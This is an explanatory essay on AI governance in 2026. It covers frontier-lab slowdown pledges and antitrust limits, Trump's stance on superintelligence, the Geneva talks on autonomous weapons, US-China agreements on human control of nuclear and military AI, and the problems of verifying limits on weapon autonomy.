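In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training models whose abilities had outpaced its safety research. One executive said unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic later wrote in an essay that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same and outsiders could verify it, according to Lawfare.

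Amodei called for slower development in September. That month, staff at AI companies also urged a slowdown, and American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's two positions are consistent if the companies are in a coordination game, where each prefers caution only when the others are cautious. However, a company can easily promise to be cautious if every competitor is, because it may never have to keep that promise.

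Critics suspect a commercial motive. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or using regulation to keep competitors out, because he wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has answered that whether regulation helps or restrains big companies depends on what it requires, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers. Strict tests could well favour companies rich enough to afford them, while a general pause would cost the leaders sales, but neither point settles whether the danger is real.

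Antitrust law also makes it risky for American companies to jointly promise to delay new models, because the promise can look like an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Customers who think such an agreement harmed them can sue for triple damages. Lawfare reports that labs fear antitrust scrutiny even when they cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that joint safety testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, and explores how antitrust policy could allow them. Sharing test results is probably easier to defend than agreeing to stop work.

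In the spring, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. A US law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other, but it would not bind developers in China.

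### Trump on superintelligence

Trump has shown little interest in such a law. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September he called fears of human extinction "things that won't happen" and estimated the American lead over China at about a year. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The lead he cites as a reason to keep going also makes slowing down less risky. If the United States is a year ahead, it could spend six months on extra safety work and still be ahead, as long as China did not speed up. The tests of hacking ability suggest a shorter lead, of four to seven months over the best downloadable models, and a six-month delay could use up all of it.

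On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He also announced that official documents would call AI "super intelligence". That name causes confusion because the word already refers to hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out. Officials who wanted to limit such machines would first need a different term for them.

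By 8 October the White House was considering how to distinguish "artificial intelligence" from "super intelligence" and how to regulate developers of advanced AI, according to The News International's *Trump draws a crucial line between 'artificial intelligence' and 'super intelligence'* (2026). In the same announcement, Trump called anyone who says "artificial intelligence" the enemy. His order on the name applies only to government agencies, according to Stanciuc's *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'* (2026). A plan to regulate the most advanced developers would be a real change, but nothing Trump said in those weeks commits him to one.

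Chinese planners can read these statements too. If they applied the same rule, they would put the chance that the United States accelerates close to 100%. If one racing country is enough to create the whole danger, they would then have no reason to hold back. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China has so far been determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders may not expect AGI soon, or may not believe that the first country to build it will dominate the others.

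## International limits on military uses of AI

A state gives up less by limiting how its military uses AI than by slowing AI development, because it can keep building better models. Even so, governments have agreed on very little. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they decided in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Outside those talks, the United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and dozens of countries have signed voluntary declarations on military AI.

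### The Geneva decision

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its parties held three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a document with no legal force, so the experts could draft for three years without settling the main dispute, which is whether the result should be legally binding.

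The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This leaves out much of what armed forces now do with AI. It would probably exclude an FPV drone with last-mile targeting, because the pilot picks the target, and Maven, because people approve the strikes. For weapons that do count, the draft combines prohibitions with regulations, a structure that Human Rights Watch (2026) called a valuable framework.

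By August more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 66 of them among the convention's 128 parties. More states, 98 in all, supported binding rules in general, according to the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

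Russia held up the opening day of the November conference in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then changed:

| Stage of the conference | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
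| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final wording differs only slightly from the 2023 mandate. The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument itself instead of its elements, but its legal status is still undecided. If it becomes a binding protocol, it will apply only to the states that ratify it.

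Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, blames both Russia and the United States, but his evidence against Russia is more specific. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and Russia also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions."

The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold points out that the outcome leaves both the United States and Russia able to veto any later move towards binding rules under the convention.

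China's position appears closer to that of the states seeking a ban, but a ban on its terms would probably have little effect on the PLA's plans. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In 2022 it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and any weapon that could be stopped after launch would not fit the description.

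Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations before the conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for binding rules by the end of 2026. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators defended the compromise as better than nothing and as proof that UN disarmament talks could still work. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward. Løvold thinks countries that are serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere.

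### Control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

The two countries could agree not to let software decide to launch nuclear weapons because they gave up almost nothing by doing so. A president has little to gain from handing over that decision and a great deal to lose if the software makes a mistake. That is true whatever the other country does, so each has good reason to keep the promise even though neither can check on the other. Countries have less reason to keep a ban on autonomous drones, because one that obeyed it while its rival cheated could lose battles.

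The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country may still use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A leader with ten minutes to decide might find it much harder than Petrov did to reject a confident recommendation from an AI system, even though a person would still formally control the decision.

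Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent more fully, and his wording there is narrower. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

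Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the US nor China has explained how the agreement will work. "Major" could mean an attack on a city or on a single patrol boat, and "involved" could describe an officer who spends an hour or 20 seconds on a target.

The Shenzhen meeting took place in the same week as the Geneva conference, where the United States was resisting binding rules. The two positions are consistent if Washington will accept principles it can interpret itself but not rules that others could hold it to. The understanding may become more useful if officials discuss what it means. In September, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two militaries could use a similar channel to agree on what counts as a major action, or to explain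 quickly that a drone attack was an accident.

### The voluntary declarations

Since 2023 governments have also signed several declarations on responsible military AI, none of them legally binding. Three came from a series of international summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started, and the United States wrote the other:

| Declaration | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
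| US Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | China and Russia |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

Most of the measures in the declarations are things that careful militaries already do, such as testing weapons, training operators and keeping a person responsible. The US Political Declaration resembles the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon had to change little to follow it. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a country has accepted a limit. A refusal is more informative, because a government that will not sign a declaration without penalties is unlikely to ratify a treaty that includes them.

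China may refuse to sign a document even when it accepts some of the content. It declined to sign the Seoul document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but agreed to much the same principle with Biden two months later. It may have preferred to deal directly with Washington, or objected to other parts of the text.

Support for these declarations fell in 2026. The United States had promoted them under Biden but stopped under Trump, which suggests that voluntary commitments may mean little after an election.

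### Checking how a weapon behaves

Arms-control inspectors have usually checked physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each destroyed land-based missiles, nearly 2,700 in total, while inspectors from the other country watched. Either country would have had to build new missiles to replace them.

Limits on autonomy are hard to verify because they apply to a machine's behavior, which its appearance may not reveal. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for a person's approval. Even if an inspector examines the software and finds the approval step, the owner can install a different version after the inspection.

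Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones, and 100 of them break the rules by attacking without approval. Inspectors who test 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), as long as the country cannot alter the drones first. If it can reset all 100 the night before, inspectors will find nothing even if they test every drone.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a drone's approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. But they would have to return to check the fingerprint, and the drone's operators could reinstall the approved version before they arrived. Surprise visits would help only if inspectors could reach the drone before its operators had time to do this.

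Watching a weapon in battle doesn't show whether it is autonomous either. If a drone keeps homing in on a truck after jammers have cut its radio link, software must be steering it. But a pilot may have chosen the truck before the link was cut, in which case the drone would not be autonomous under the Geneva draft.

Drones could keep secure records of who approved each attack, which would help investigators after an accident. But the records might also show a rival how the drones find their targets. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Ding's work on a similar problem in nuclear safety. Rivals could share complex safety technology only if they trusted each other a good deal, because sharing it risked exposing sensitive information.

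Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions legally requires many countries to review their new weapons, as Human Rights Watch noted in January. These reviews may prevent some bad designs, but each government conducts its own and seldom publishes the results, so the reviews do little to reassure an enemy.

Limits on where drones may go, or how many may operate there, are much easier to check. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones 20 miles from each other's coasts, radar operators could spot a violation whatever software the drone was running. Such a rule would reduce the risk of an accidental clash, though it would not stop a machine from choosing its own targets elsewhere.

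### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. At the time, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that autumn, and a Chinese company was marketing another. More than 100 states have joined the ban, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army appears to have used such lasers widely since.

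The ban on blinding lasers succeeded without inspectors, mainly because armies gave up little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Armies also kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. Governments acted before blinding lasers were common, so few officers or manufacturers had much to lose.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either. The Soviet Union signed it, then violated it by expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that also did civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president,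 Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violations in 1992.

The United States ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, but this did not reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet bioweapons official who later defected, had believed the Americans were still hiding a programme. Neither treaty had inspectors, so their absence alone cannot explain why one worked and the other failed. Inspectors matter much more when a country strongly wants the forbidden weapon and can hide it.

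| | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High, in Soviet eyes | Very low | High, especially against jamming |
| Line between allowed and forbidden | Fairly clear | Blurred by medical and defensive research | Blurred by AI that advises leaders | Can depend on a software setting |
| Chance that others notice cheating | Good if armies use them widely | Poor | Poor | Poor, even in battle |
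| Timing of limits | Before wide use | After several states had built them | Before any known use | After early use in war |

Countries have little reason to break the promise about nuclear decisions, and this is also the most important feature of the laser ban. Autonomous weapons are more like biological weapons. They are easy to hide among permitted technology, and countries that expect to fight may value them highly.

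A limit also has to seem fair to both sides. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, point to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. A ban on autonomous weapons would also affect countries unequally. Ukraine, for instance, wants autonomy partly because Russia has more soldiers.

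Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty without the major powers, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, though the landmine ban helped to reduce production and trade. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania later left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted the option of using mines again. Countries that felt threatened would have a similar reason to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons, and they might need only a software update to start using such weapons.
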